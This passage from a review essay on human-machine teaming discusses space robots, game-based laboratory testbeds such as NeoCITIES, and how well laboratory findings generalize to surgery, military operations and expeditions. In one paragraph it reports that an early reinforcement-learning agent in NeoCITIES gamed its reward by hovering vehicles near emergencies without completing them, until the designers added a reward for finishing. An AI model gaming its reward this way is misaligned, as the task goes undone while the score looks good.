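Assistants for equipment faults work in a similar way. Researchers at Texas A&M University developed one called Daphne-AT for spacecraft crews. It compares unusual sensor readings with the patterns that known faults produce, suggests likely causes and shows the crew the matching procedures. This can save the crew from searching through manuals. It is least useful for faults that nobody listed in advance, which are also the ones a crew would most want to ask Earth about. It remains an adviser rather than a teammate until it can take on part of the repair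 and adjust to what the crew finds.

### Simulated missions

On July 24, 2025, NASA astronaut Jonny Kim directed four robots at a mock Martian site near Munich while orbiting Earth. He could use the robots together and let them act partly or fully on their own as he explored the site and collected samples (DLR, 2025). A chatbot, Neal AI, answered his questions. The test imitated a mission in which astronauts orbit Mars and send robots to the surface. It did not need to simulate a long communication delay, because the astronauts and robots would be close to each other on such a mission.

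This test went further than those with the Astrobees because one person had to divide work among several machines toward a shared goal. *Who's a good robot dog?*, Space.com's report on the test, sums up the result as "Enthusiasm." That is a reason to continue, but a mission planner would need to know how often Kim had to correct a robot and whether he collected more samples than he would have by steering each robot himself.

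NASA is testing other robots on Earth for indoor chores. Carroll writes in *NASA Equips Astronauts, Industry with Robotic Intelligence* (2026) that NASA "could use robots" for routine tasks on the Moon. NASA reports that a robotic arm at a test facility in Houston moved cargo bags between a hatch and a bin. The agency built the facility to adapt robots from Earth for logistics and maintenance inside habitats on the Moon and Mars, according to NASA's account of its humanoid robots. Some of these demonstrations involve no autonomy. A photograph in *Reliable Robots* (Grimm, 2026) shows a humanoid lifting a duffel bag while a man with a headset and hand controllers apparently controls it.

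Simulated missions with isolated crews would be a better test of a teammate. From June 2023 to July 2024, four volunteers spent 378 days in a mock Mars habitat in Houston, where NASA delayed their messages and simulated equipment failures. NASA ran the mission mainly to study the crew's health and performance. The same setting could show how a crew uses medical software after living with it for months, including whether they still check its advice. Researchers could stage one emergency with the software and a comparable one without it, vary the order between crews, and include a case in which the software's diagnosis is wrong.

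Little research of this kind exists. Space operations account for only 2% of the 104 studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*.

### Polar, undersea and cave expeditions

Expeditions on Earth have used robots for years, mostly as instruments. In January 2020, scientists melted a hole through about 600 meters of ice on Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica and lowered a slim robot called Icefin into the water below. Operators on the surface steered it through a cable toward the place where the glacier meets the seabed. Icefin went where no diver could and took measurements that the scientists could not have obtained otherwise. It was still an instrument with no role of its own in the team, because the scientists decided where it went.

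An instrument can also be autonomous. In 2007, a robot called DEPTHX explored Zacatón, a flooded sinkhole in Mexico more than 300 meters deep. It operated without a cable, built a map from its sonar readings as it moved, used the map to navigate, and collected samples. DEPTHX made far more decisions than Icefin, but the people at the surface mostly waited for its results.

Robots searching a cave can work more closely with people. In September 2021, DARPA held the final of its Subterranean Challenge in a former limestone mine in Kentucky. Teams of robots searched tunnels and cave passages for objects such as backpacks and dummies representing survivors, while one person per team supervised from outside. Rock blocks radio signals, so the robots had to keep exploring while out of contact and report their finds when the link returned. A Mars crew and mission control would face a similar problem,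 with people and machines in different places. Unlike real survivors, the dummies could not get worse during the search.

The clearest attempt at a teammate comes from diving. Divers normally work in pairs so that each can help if the other panics or runs out of air. Between 2014 and 2016, the European project CADDY built a robotic "diving buddy" and tried it with divers in the sea off Croatia. The robot could recognize hand signals, guide a diver to a location and watch for signs of trouble. The diver and the robot had to keep adjusting to each other. Someone planning to replace a human buddy would still need to know whether the robot could help a diver in an emergency.

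### Grading the uses

The grades use the same scales as before. NASA built and launched the Astrobees, which counts as at least as firm a commitment as buying them. The test with Kim falls between a simulation and a field trial because the astronaut, the robots and the link from orbit were real, but the Martian landscape was not.

| Use | Commitment | Demonstration | Basis for the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
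| Astrobee as a flying laboratory | 4 | 4 | Six years of experiments under supervision from the ground |
| Flying robot that takes over crew chores | 1 | 3 | NASA says robots "could one day" do this; researchers have tried some of the sensors on the station |
| CIMON as a conversational assistant | 3 | 3 | Demonstrations on the station |
| Medical adviser | 3 | 2 | A NASA contract with Google; simulated cases |
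| Robot that fetches medical equipment | 3 | 1 | A joint project of NASA and Google at the proof-of-concept stage |
| Surface robots directed by an astronaut in orbit | 3 | 2–3 | DLR's test with Kim |
| Joy as an autonomous cargo handler | 1 | None | Plans for 2027 and later |
| Polar, undersea and cave robots as instruments | 4 | 4 | Use on scientific expeditions |
| Robotic diving buddy | 3 | 3 | A funded European project with trials at sea |

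The idea that a machine will be a full member of a Mars crew is based only on plans. No space agency has assigned a machine that role on a scheduled mission, and any machine considered for it would also have to meet the safety rules for crewed spacecraft.

Some of the strongest reasons for putting robots on spacecraft have little to do with teamwork. Alexandrov and colleagues cite a 2018 concept in which Gateway, a proposed station near the Moon, would have no crew more than 85% of the time. Robots could find leaks and unload cargo in the crew's absence. They would need a great deal of autonomy, but would have human teammates only when a crew arrived. The crew would first have to learn from the robots what had changed.

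## What laboratory studies ask teams to do

Machines have yet to become full teammates in operating rooms, squadrons or spacecraft, so researchers study machine teammates mostly through controlled laboratory tasks such as games and simulations. Two reviews from 2026 show what people and machines do in these tasks, which is often less than the word "team" suggests.

### Who is on the team and what they do

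Hughes and Habli searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" or a variant of it in the title or keywords. They kept 53 papers, which described 54 experiments. They discarded 111 papers that used the phrase only for the combined performance of people and AI and gave no further details of the setup.

In 34 of the 54 experiments, one person worked with one AI. Larger teams had either several people with one AI or one person with several AIs. None combined several people with several AIs, although a flight of crewed fighters and drones would.

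In 18 experiments, the person's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. On a platform called CAJA, for example, an AI labels a box as defective or not, and a person decides whether to accept the label. The AI advised people in 32 of the experiments and managed others in only two. We can therefore learn mostly about advisers from these experiments, such as the US Air Force's planning software, rather than about teammates.

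Even a task as simple as CAJA can produce a useful result. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* summarizes a study in which Bansal and colleagues used it to show that an update can make an AI more accurate but make its team perform worse. People had learned when the old version tended to be wrong, and the update made that knowledge out of date.

### Five types of team

Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments using a classification that psychologists developed for human teams. They compared the type of interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who led, and who communicated with whom. Five types covered 42 of the 54 experiments:

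| Type | Experiments | How the members work | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One person and one AI take turns, and one of them, usually the person, is in charge | An AI suggests what a picture shows, and a person chooses the final label |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles work at the same time and share leadership | Three people and an AI rescue survivors in the game *Minecraft* |
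| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI with different roles go back and forth, and one of them leads | A person and an AI prepare meals in the game *Overcooked* |
| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI have the same role and share leadership | A person and an AI score goals in *Rocket League*, a game of soccer with cars |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members have the same role and share leadership | Three or four people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz |

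Findings about one type of team may not apply to another. A finding about sharing the lead in *Rocket League* is of little use to someone designing an AI assistant for a person who always makes the final decision. Team size is also a poor guide to whether findings will apply, since three of the five types consist of one person and one AI.

A reader can use the classification to look for experiments whose teams resemble one being planned. In surgery, for instance, everyone works at once, in different roles, under one leader. By Hughes and Habli's coding, only one of the 54 experiments combined intensive work with a single designated leader. In that experiment, a person taught five simulated drones how to move, which is weak evidence for how a surgeon would work with an autonomous assistant.

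Hughes and Habli also question whether some of these groups are teams. They find it hard to say how an AI assistant differs from a tool, and the two equanimity types lack the complementary abilities that a common definition of human-AI teaming requires. Excluding these three types would remove 25 experiments, or 46% of the sample. Hughes classified the experiments alone, so someone else might classify the borderline cases differently.

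The search also missed experiments described only with the term "human-autonomy teams". Including them would probably not have changed the results much, since few of the studies in O'Neill's review took place in the field either.

### What a domain label means

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* sorts its 104 studies by field of application. The largest group, at 22%, concerns teamwork in general. Gaming and entertainment account for 19%, aviation and military operations for 12%, emergency response for 11% (about 11 studies), healthcare for 9% and space for 2% (about two studies).

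The reviewers take these shares as a sign that research is moving into operational settings. However, they assigned each study to a domain by its "main task setting or intended use context", so a label may show only whom the authors hoped to help, not that the study took place in a cockpit, ambulance or hospital. One of the studies under emergency response is an experiment with NeoCITIES, a computer game in which online workers sent imaginary fire trucks around a fictional city.

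In *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*, 25 people without first-aid training treated a mannequin for bleeding while ChatGPT-3 gave instructions in the role of an emergency call taker. Untrained participants were a reasonable choice, since bystanders often have to help before an ambulance arrives. But the emergency was simulated, so the study cannot show how people would follow the instructions with a life at stake.

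Of the 104 studies in the review, 24 were mainly about performance, 10 about team processes such as coordination and shared understanding, and eight about communication. A planner who wants to know whether a machine will give a warning in time therefore has far fewer than 104 relevant studies.

### A session of NeoCITIES

In NeoCITIES, three players run the emergency services of a fictional college town. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, used it to compare teams of three people, two people and one AI, one person and two AIs, and three AIs. There were ten teams of each kind. A session went as follows:

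1. Participants logged in through a web link. The researchers had recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Each took charge of the police, the fire service or the hazardous-materials unit, and learned which teammates, if any, were AI.
2. They read a training page with short videos on how to send out vehicles and use the map. The game did not start until everyone had reached the bottom of the page.
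3. Emergencies appeared on the screen, each with a countdown. An apartment fire needed only a fire truck, but a tanker collision needed a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, so all three players had to act. Some emergencies required the vehicles to arrive in a particular order.
4. Players chose where to send their vehicles, which traveled at different speeds. Each vehicle finished its job as soon as it arrived. People could type messages to one another, but the AI sent none.
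5. After five minutes the players saw their score and started the next round. After five rounds, they spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire about how well the team members understood one another and worked together.

The session took 40 minutes, and each participant earned $3.

#### How the game keeps score

The game first scores each emergency:

event score = (end − start) ÷ (limit − start) × difficulty

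Here, start is when the emergency appears, end is when the last correct vehicle arrives, and limit is when time runs out. Difficulty ranges from 1 to 3. A low score is good. An emergency that the team resolves at once scores 0, and one that it never resolves scores its full difficulty. The game adds up the event scores to get a raw score, which it converts to a scale on which higher is better:

team score = 100 × (worst − raw) ÷ (worst − best + 1)

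Worst is the raw score of a team that does nothing, and best is the raw score of a team that resolves everything immediately. Suppose a round has only two emergencies. The team resolves a tanker collision of difficulty 3 halfway through the time allowed and misses a fire of difficulty 1. The collision adds 1.5 to the raw score and the fire adds 1, for a total of 2.5. The worst raw score is 4 and the best is 0, so the team score is 100 × 1.5 ÷ 5 = 30.

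The formula rewards sending the right vehicles quickly. A warning or a question improves the score only if it makes a vehicle arrive sooner.

The game's measure of team situation awareness is also based on the vehicles. Teams earn up to three points for sending the right ones and up to two for having them arrive close together. A team can therefore score well without anyone predicting what will happen next, although researchers usually include such prediction in their definition of situation awareness.

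#### How the AI learned to play

The AI learned all three roles over 200,000 simulated rounds through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. *Designing Human-Autonomy Teaming Experiments Through Reinforcement Learning* (Schelble, Canonico and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version that kept vehicles near an emergency without completing the job, because it earned rewards for being close. The designers fixed this by adding a reward for finishing.

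#### What the experiment found

Teams of three AIs scored highest. The mixed teams scored about 17% lower, but roughly twice as high as the all-human teams. It made no significant difference whether a mixed team had one AI or two.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people in all-human teams rated their sense of shared understanding at 75, compared with 44 in teams with one AI and 43 in teams with two. McNeese and colleagues conclude that this feeling did not predict performance. Across all the teams with human members, higher ratings went with lower performance scores.

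The differences in score are too large to be due to chance, but they show mainly that trained software sends out vehicles better than beginners do. The AI had played 200,000 rounds, while the people had read one page of instructions. The experiment gives no sign that people and AI helped each other perform better, since the highest-scoring teams had no people. It also does not show how a team develops, because scores did not change significantly over the five rounds.

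The study's design partly explains the low ratings for mixed teams. The questionnaire asked people whether their teammates had effective listening skills and tried to express their opinions, and an AI that never sends a message is bound to score badly on both.

The link between high ratings and low scores could come entirely from the difference between all-human and mixed teams, because all-human teams had both the highest ratings and the lowest scores. To find out whether shared understanding helps a mixed team, researchers would have to compare mixed teams with one another.

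*Let's Think Together!*, another study that used NeoCITIES, suggests that communication does matter. Shared understanding developed in a similar way in mixed and all-human teams, and communication sped it up. Mixed teams benefited in particular from messages about actions and from stating their goals explicitly. The 2021 experiment did not include a machine that could talk, so it does not show that a silent machine is good enough.

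### Cooking and rescue games

*Overcooked* is a commercial video game in which players work together in a kitchen to fill food orders. In one experiment that Hughes and Habli describe, each player could do only some of the steps, such as chopping or frying, so neither the person nor the AI could finish a meal alone. The person led and told the AI which steps to do. Researchers can change the recipe to give the players more or less work to divide. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) compared possible test tasks and looked at versions of the game with apple juice, onion soup, sushi and salad.

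The cooking game requires coordination, since a player who chops too slowly leaves the other with nothing to fry. The orders are clear, though, and both players can see the kitchen. A surgical assistant must also have the right thing ready at the right moment, but may have to work out what that is from a change in the surgeon's plan.

Researchers can turn *Minecraft*, a game set in a world of blocks, into a disaster site. Several *Minecraft* rescue tasks come from Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams, a DARPA research program. In the experiment that Hughes and Habli list, three people and an AI had different roles in rescuing survivors, shared leadership and could communicate with one another.

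*Minecraft* rescue and NeoCITIES are both about disasters, but the *Minecraft* task is closer to the work of a search crew and NeoCITIES to that of a dispatcher. A NeoCITIES player sees the emergencies on a screen and decides which vehicles to send. A *Minecraft* player moves a character through the site, so teammates may be in different places and know different things.

### Why researchers use these tasks

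Games let researchers control what happens. *NeoCITIES* (Hellar and Hall, 2009) explains that an earlier version of the simulation allowed repeatable experiments on how performance changes with the pace of a crisis, the flow of data or the players' stress. In the 2021 experiment, every team faced the same emergencies in the same order, which a fire department could not arrange for real crews. The researchers could therefore rule out easier emergencies as the reason one kind of team did better.

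Laboratory tasks that give researchers more control are usually less detailed. According to *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed, Escape Room Simulation*, a good test task has to be simple enough to analyze thoroughly but rich enough for people and machines to interact. A newer disaster simulation from Carnegie Mellon University is meant to provide both control and detail. In it, floods spread and one infrastructure failure causes another, but researchers can still set up controlled variations of each scenario.

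Laboratory tasks also let a machine fail safely. In the first-aid study, participants treating a mannequin followed instructions that were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. This was a valuable finding about how readily people obey a machine, but the same obedience could have killed a real patient.

Cost is another reason. The 60 participants in the 2021 NeoCITIES experiment earned $180 in total. By contrast, *Enhancing Mass Casualty Triage Training Through Human-AI Collaboration* notes that live exercises for sorting casualties take a great deal of time and money. It adds that game-based training has produced comparable results, but this finding is about training people and does not show that a machine tested in a game will work at a disaster site.

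Schelble and colleagues point out that people learn simple games quickly and make fewer errors in them, and that an AI needs less time to train on them. Reinforcement learning also requires a task with a score, which favors work with a clear right answer and leaves out much of what a good colleague does, such as raising a doubt that turns out to be unfounded.

In many earlier experiments, a person played the part of the AI, a method known as Wizard of Oz. It lets researchers study how people react to a supposed machine without building one, but they learn little about the mistakes a real one would make.

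Schelble and colleagues argue that a simple task can keep its ecological validity if it has a realistic or easily understood story. Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's task, people and conditions resemble the field setting it is meant to inform. A story about a tanker collision makes the task more realistic, but the participants are still online workers rather than firefighters, and the story adds no real consequences for failure.

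How much realism a study needs depends on its purpose. Asiala and colleagues rate test tasks on how much team members depend on one another, how sophisticated the machine is, and how directly the task relates to the real work. They suggest that basic research on what makes people trust a machine teammate may need only moderate relevance to the real work, as long as the other two are high. Tests of a particular machine for a particular job may need all three to be high. For example, *Overcooked* could be suitable for studying how people adapt to a partner but not for deciding whether a hospital should buy a surgical robot.

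## What field teams have that laboratory teams lack

Eight features are common in operating rooms, military units and expeditions but rare in laboratory experiments. Each affects how people and machines behave, so a study that leaves one out can overstate or understate how well a team would do in the field. Where a feature can either help or harm, the direction of the error is uncertain. Readers who want to apply a laboratory result to a planned team can start by checking which of these features the study left out.

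### Professional expertise

Professionals know what usually goes wrong in their work, so they can catch a machine's mistakes. They also have firm habits and may reject good advice that conflicts with them. Students and online workers have neither the knowledge nor the habits. The beginners in the 2021 NeoCITIES experiment, for example, did not know the task well enough to correct the trained software they played alongside.

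*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies of people working with machine agents, cites an image-classification experiment by Pinski and colleagues. The experiment indicated that people who know about AI complement it better but may be less willing to work with it. It tested knowledge of AI rather than of medicine or flying, so it is only indirect evidence about surgeons and pilots.

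Laboratory studies that test beginners instead of experts could overstate or understate a machine's value. Beginners perform worse than experts, which exaggerates the machine's advantage over people. But an expert who knew when to overrule the same machine might also get better results with it than a beginner does.

### Several people with several machines

A team of n members contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so one person and one machine form a single pair, while two pilots with four drones each form a team of ten with 45 pairs. Most of those pairs never need to communicate, but someone has to decide which ones do. An order to one drone can also change what the other members should do. Wang and colleagues warn of role confusion in such teams. For example, if a machine in a medical team wrongly took over a person's job, the mistake could delay decisions and reduce trust.

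Coworkers also affect how each person treats a machine. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012), in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, tested a snack-delivering robot in a workplace for four months, and each employee used it for two months. Its visits prompted politeness, mimicry, comparisons between coworkers and jealousy. An experiment with one participant at a time could not have revealed the comparisons or the jealousy.

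Results from one person working with one machine are likely to be too favorable to apply to a larger team, where several AIs may need a person's attention at the same time or give conflicting advice. McNeese and colleagues' mixed teams did no worse with two AIs than with one, but those AIs were silent and could not cause either problem.

### A long shared history with changing membership

People who work together for months learn one another's habits, which probably helped the expert camera assistant in Gao and colleagues' test. A replacement has to learn these habits from the beginning, and a software update can suddenly make a familiar machine unpredictable.

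Crews in isolated, confined and extreme environments can develop in very different ways. *A Qualitative Investigation of Teamwork in Extreme Environments* (Olenick, Eggler and colleagues, 2025) used members' daily journals to study nine teams that each spent about six weeks in Antarctica. How well a team functioned often depended on its particular circumstances, and social relationships were especially important. These teams were human, but a machine would have to fit into the same relationships, so a machine that suited one crew might disrupt another. *Identifying Team Decision Making Factors in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme Environments* (2026) also notes that differences between missions and crews make such findings hard to generalize.

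Some problems also take too long to appear in a 40-minute laboratory game. Researchers tracked conflicts in eight isolated crews, and all eight had reported at least one by about day 90.

Few experiments let a team develop. Hughes and Habli could not always tell how long a team was meant to last, so they judged whether its task would happen once or continue in real life. Wang and colleagues found that even researchers who had taken teams into real-world settings had not assessed whether the teams could adapt to different conditions.

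It is uncertain how the lack of a shared history affects laboratory results. Familiarity can improve coordination, but a crew may also stop checking a machine that has worked well for months, and crews lose time whenever their members change.

### Rank and legal responsibility

In field teams, rank determines whose decision stands when members disagree. Laboratory tasks rarely produce a serious disagreement. Hughes and Habli looked for negotiation in their 54 experiments and found none, because no experiment deliberately gave the people and the AI opposing views.

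Unclear authority may have hurt teamwork in a simulated space mission called HUBES. The crew regularly did a computer task that required everyone to act together under time pressure. Members challenged the commander's leadership during the first 8 to 10 weeks, and the crew's efficiency at the task fell steadily over the mission. Three crews in other simulations stayed fairly consistent. However, HUBES had only one crew, and one member later became alienated from the others, so the leadership dispute may not have caused the decline.

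Legal responsibility gives people a further reason to check a machine. A surgeon who accepts a wrong recommendation may have to defend the decision in court, while a volunteer in an experiment loses little. The surgeon might therefore check more carefully, or follow the machine because overruling it would be hard to justify afterwards. It is unclear how well experiments without this responsibility predict how much professionals will rely on a machine. These experiments probably overstate how fast teams work, because obtaining approval takes time.

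### Danger, stress and fatigue

People under pressure have less time to think and may follow whatever gives clear directions. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each person to a conference room. For some people, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed toward a back exit instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter.

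All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot during the emergency, although half had watched it navigate badly minutes earlier. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. In further tests, volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

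The smoke may not explain all of the difference. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were safe, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Still, the results give planners reason to doubt that people who reject a faulty machine in a calm experiment would also reject one in a fire. If a design depends on people catching the machine's errors, a calm test is likely to overstate how well the design will work.

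The fire experiment was too short to show the effects of fatigue, which can take much longer to develop. The crew's mood worsened sharply around the one-year mark both in Mars-500, a 520-day simulated mission, and in an Antarctic winter party.

### Surroundings that degrade sensing

Blood on a lens, dust or dim light can make a machine's input differ from its training data. The National Academies warn that neural networks can perform poorly when inputs differ even slightly. People may then have to take over unexpectedly, often when the same conditions make their own work harder.

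The committee cites a study by Beede and colleagues of software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in clinics in Thailand. The software was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but unusable in the clinics, and the researchers discovered why only by working there. The causes included social as well as physical conditions, so poor sensing was not the only possible problem. The rabbit appendectomies are a more direct example because the software for recognizing the phase of the operation failed on images from an unfamiliar endoscope.

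Results from clean conditions are usually too favorable to the machine, except when the real surroundings impair people more than the machine. For example, a comparison in clear air would underrate a drone with a heat-sensing camera, because the drone's main advantage appears only in smoke or darkness.

### Lost or hostile communications

Team members who lose contact have to act on old information. An enemy can also send false information or disguise what a machine's sensors detect. The National Academies note that people may have to watch for such attacks as well as supervise a machine that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

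Communication can decline even when the link works. In three simulated space missions, the commanders' daily written reports to mission control became shorter as the missions went on. A machine on Earth that used those reports to plan the crew's work would have had less and less information, and on a Mars mission the signal delay would slow any request for more. Jamming, as in Ukraine, disrupts communication more immediately.

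Laboratory results are too favorable if every message arrives immediately and unaltered. Researchers can partly correct for this by interrupting the communication link during a session. Gorman and colleagues developed a way to measure how people and machines in a simulated system behave before, during and after a disruption. The National Academies consider such methods promising but in need of more validation.

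### The organization's other work

Laboratory participants usually have one job, whereas people in the field have to fit a machine into their other work. Mutlu and Forlizzi's *Robots in Organizations* (2008) examines a hospital where a delivery robot called TUG traveled the corridors and used the elevators by itself, then announced its arrival. Staff in the post-natal ward loved it, and one called it "my buddy", according to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*. Staff in the oncology ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it could not detect whether it was a good time to interrupt.

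In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot attributes the difference to the work around the robot. The post-natal unit had fewer critical situations, and its staff had fewer things to do at once. A maintenance worker who did not have to transport patients was always there to load the linen onto the robot. Boinot concludes that designers should adapt such a robot to the unit where it will work rather than to the whole hospital.

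Matsumoto, Ghosh and colleagues note in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency department staff can be interrupted as often as every six minutes, which raises the risk of errors that harm patients. At that rate, even a robot that needed attention twice an hour would increase interruptions by a fifth.

TUG was a delivery machine. A teammate would probably need attention more often, because it would ask questions and give warnings. Tests on people with nothing else to do therefore probably overstate how well a teammate would work in a busy unit, though they may be about right for a quiet one.

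### Comparing a study with a setting

| Feature | Surgery | Military operations | Expeditions | Laboratory result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional expertise | Surgeons, nurses and anesthetists | Pilots, battle managers and other specialists | Often one person for each skill | Uncertain |
| Several people with several machines | Several people, usually one robot | Several of both | A small crew, ground staff and sometimes several robots | Too favorable |
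| Long shared history, changing membership | Staff change between operations | Units train together, but members leave | The same crew for months, with few replacements | Uncertain |
| Rank and legal responsibility | The surgeon leads and answers for the operation | Chain of command and rules on force | A commander, sometimes with mission control | Uncertain; too favorable on speed |
| Danger, stress and fatigue | Danger mainly to the patient; long operations | Danger to the team and to others | Danger to the whole crew; months of isolation | Too favorable if people must catch errors |
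| Surroundings that degrade sensing | Blood, smoke and swollen tissue | Weather, dust and camouflage | Changing interiors, ice and dark water | Usually too favorable |
| Lost or hostile communications | Noise and missed cues | Jamming and deception | Delays and lost links | Too favorable |
| The organization's other work | Emergencies, teaching and the next patient | Other missions and maintenance | Repairs, science and chores | Too favorable for busy teams |

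A feature that laboratory tasks lack matters only if the planned setting has it. Jamming, for instance, is a minor concern for a camera in an operating room. Settings that look equally harsh can also differ. *Teamwork in extreme environments*, a 2020 doctoral thesis, distinguishes systems made up of several teams from isolated, confined crews. Most military operations resemble the multi-team systems, while most expeditions resemble the isolated crews, so a finding about a polar crew may not apply to a battle.

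If each omission makes a study's result too favorable, the reader can treat that result as an upper limit. The direction of the error is less clear for Gao and colleagues' pig operations. These involved surgeons and living tissue, so they matched human surgery in expertise and surroundings. They lacked a human patient for whom the surgeon was responsible and a team that had worked with the camera for months. Surgeons might take over from the camera more often with a human patient, or less often once they knew the camera well.

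### The case for artificial tasks

Most quantitative studies of isolated crews cover fewer than five teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of one factor from the peculiarities of each crew. Cohesive teams of firefighters and special-operations soldiers tend to perform better, but the data from isolated crews are too uncertain to show whether cohesion helps or harms performance.

The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments in *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the laboratory. Mook argued that researchers often do not intend their results to apply there directly. They may want to test what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or to show "what can occur, even if it rarely does". For example, Bansal and colleagues' box-sorting game showed that a more accurate AI can make a team perform worse. This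 is a good reason to test the whole team after the AI is updated, whether or not the game resembles a factory.

Artificial conditions can strengthen a result. Nass and colleagues' participants came to feel they were on a team with a 1996 computer. If people can feel that way about such a machine, they probably can about a far more capable one.

By this reasoning, a task must keep the relationships that the theory is about but need not look like the field. To study how a surgeon and a camera coordinate, for example, researchers could have a player trace a path through a dark maze while a machine steers the only light, and could change the path halfway through. The maze would not look like an operating room, but each member's movements would change what the other should do next, as in surgery. Researchers would learn less about coordination from a realistic picture of an operating room in which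 the player only approved the machine's suggestions.

Hughes and Habli also show that how similar two activities look can be a poor guide to whether they involve the same types of task. By their coding, scoring goals with an AI in a video game involves the same types as piloting an aircraft with one, while two rescue simulations can involve different types.

Berkowitz and Donnerstein argue in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) that whether a result generalizes depends on what participants take the situation and their own actions to mean, rather than on how realistic the setting looks. Their argument helps show which of the eight features a laboratory can supply. Researchers can easily add a second machine, a commander or a broken link, but real consequences are much harder to supply.

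Mook's defense is weaker when someone is deciding whether to buy a machine. The buyer needs to know how often an effect will occur and how large it will be, so the result must hold outside the laboratory. Yoel Inbar, another psychologist, argues in *Unjustified generalization* that researchers often apply laboratory results, without good grounds, to the real situations that inspired the research. A study can therefore be sound by Mook's standard and still mislead a buyer if its conclusion recommends the machine for hospitals.

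### How often laboratory results hold in the field

In *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (2012), Gregory Mitchell tested how well laboratory effects in psychology match those in the field. He collected 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Each comparison was between the average effect under laboratory or less realistic conditions and the average under field or more realistic conditions. He expressed effects on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and the sign gives the direction.

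| Comparisons | Correlation between laboratory and field effects | Effects that changed sign |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 30 of 215 (14%) |
| Industrial-organizational psychology, which studies people at work | 0.89 | 2 of 71 (3%) |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 21 of 80 (26%) |
| Small laboratory effects | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects | 0.83 | 3% |

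The overall correlation is close to the 0.73 that Craig Anderson and colleagues found in a smaller comparison in 1999. It excludes one extreme pair of results, and including that pair would lower it to 0.64. A change of sign means that the effect ran in the opposite direction in the field, as it would if a machine's explanations improved decisions in the laboratory but made them worse at work.

A high correlation does not mean that the effects are the same size. If every field effect were exactly half the laboratory effect, the correlation would be a perfect 1. The line that Mitchell fitted to the comparisons was:

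field effect = 0.639 × laboratory effect + 0.062

A laboratory effect of 0.50 therefore corresponds to an average field effect of about 0.38. Across all the comparisons, laboratory and field effects differed by an average of only 0.01 because overestimates and underestimates canceled out. But the standard deviation of the differences was 0.18, slightly more than the average effect of 0.17, so a single laboratory finding can differ substantially from the corresponding field effect.

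These comparisons come from human psychology, so they are only a rough guide to teams with machines. The most relevant may be the 43 comparisons about groups of people, for which the correlation was 0.63. In Anderson's earlier data, social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group, was about half as strong in the field as in the laboratory.

The results give some support to researchers who want laboratory tasks to resemble real work. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell observed that industrial-organizational psychologists often "try to bring the field into the lab". Social psychologists more often try to produce the same thoughts or feelings by different means, and their results carried over to the field less well.

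Realism may not explain the difference, because industrial-organizational psychologists also studied more large effects, which generally carry over better to the field. Among small effects alone, their laboratory and field results still correlated more strongly than those of social psychologists (0.53 against 0.30), but the margins of error overlap. Mitchell offers other possible explanations, including that researchers who distrust laboratory studies take more care to make their own apply outside the laboratory.

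The comparisons also cover only topics that researchers had studied often enough, in both kinds of setting, to pool the results. A new finding from one experiment with a machine teammate has not been studied that often, so it may be less reliable than the findings compared here. Mitchell adds that even a high correlation may not justify adopting a program whose costs are high relative to its likely benefits. A large laboratory effect is a good reason to pay for a trial in the planned setting. If the laboratory effect is small, the trial first has to establish whether the machine helps there at all.

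## Coordination in the laboratory and in the field

In a series of experiments in Mesa, Arizona, researchers recorded how a software pilot and two people exchanged information while flying a simulated drone together. Unlike the silent AI in the NeoCITIES experiment, this pilot could send and answer messages, so researchers could see where communication broke down.

### The software pilot and its crew

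Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe the main experiment, which McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) later published as *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. A pilot, a navigator and a photographer had to photograph targets on the ground during five 40-minute missions. They could communicate only by text chat. Each good photograph required three exchanges in a fixed order:

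1. Information: the navigator tells the pilot which target comes next and what limits on speed and altitude apply there.
2. Negotiation: the pilot and the photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera.
3. Feedback: the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good, so that the aircraft can move on.

The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a system that simulates steps in human thinking, such as retrieving a memory. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

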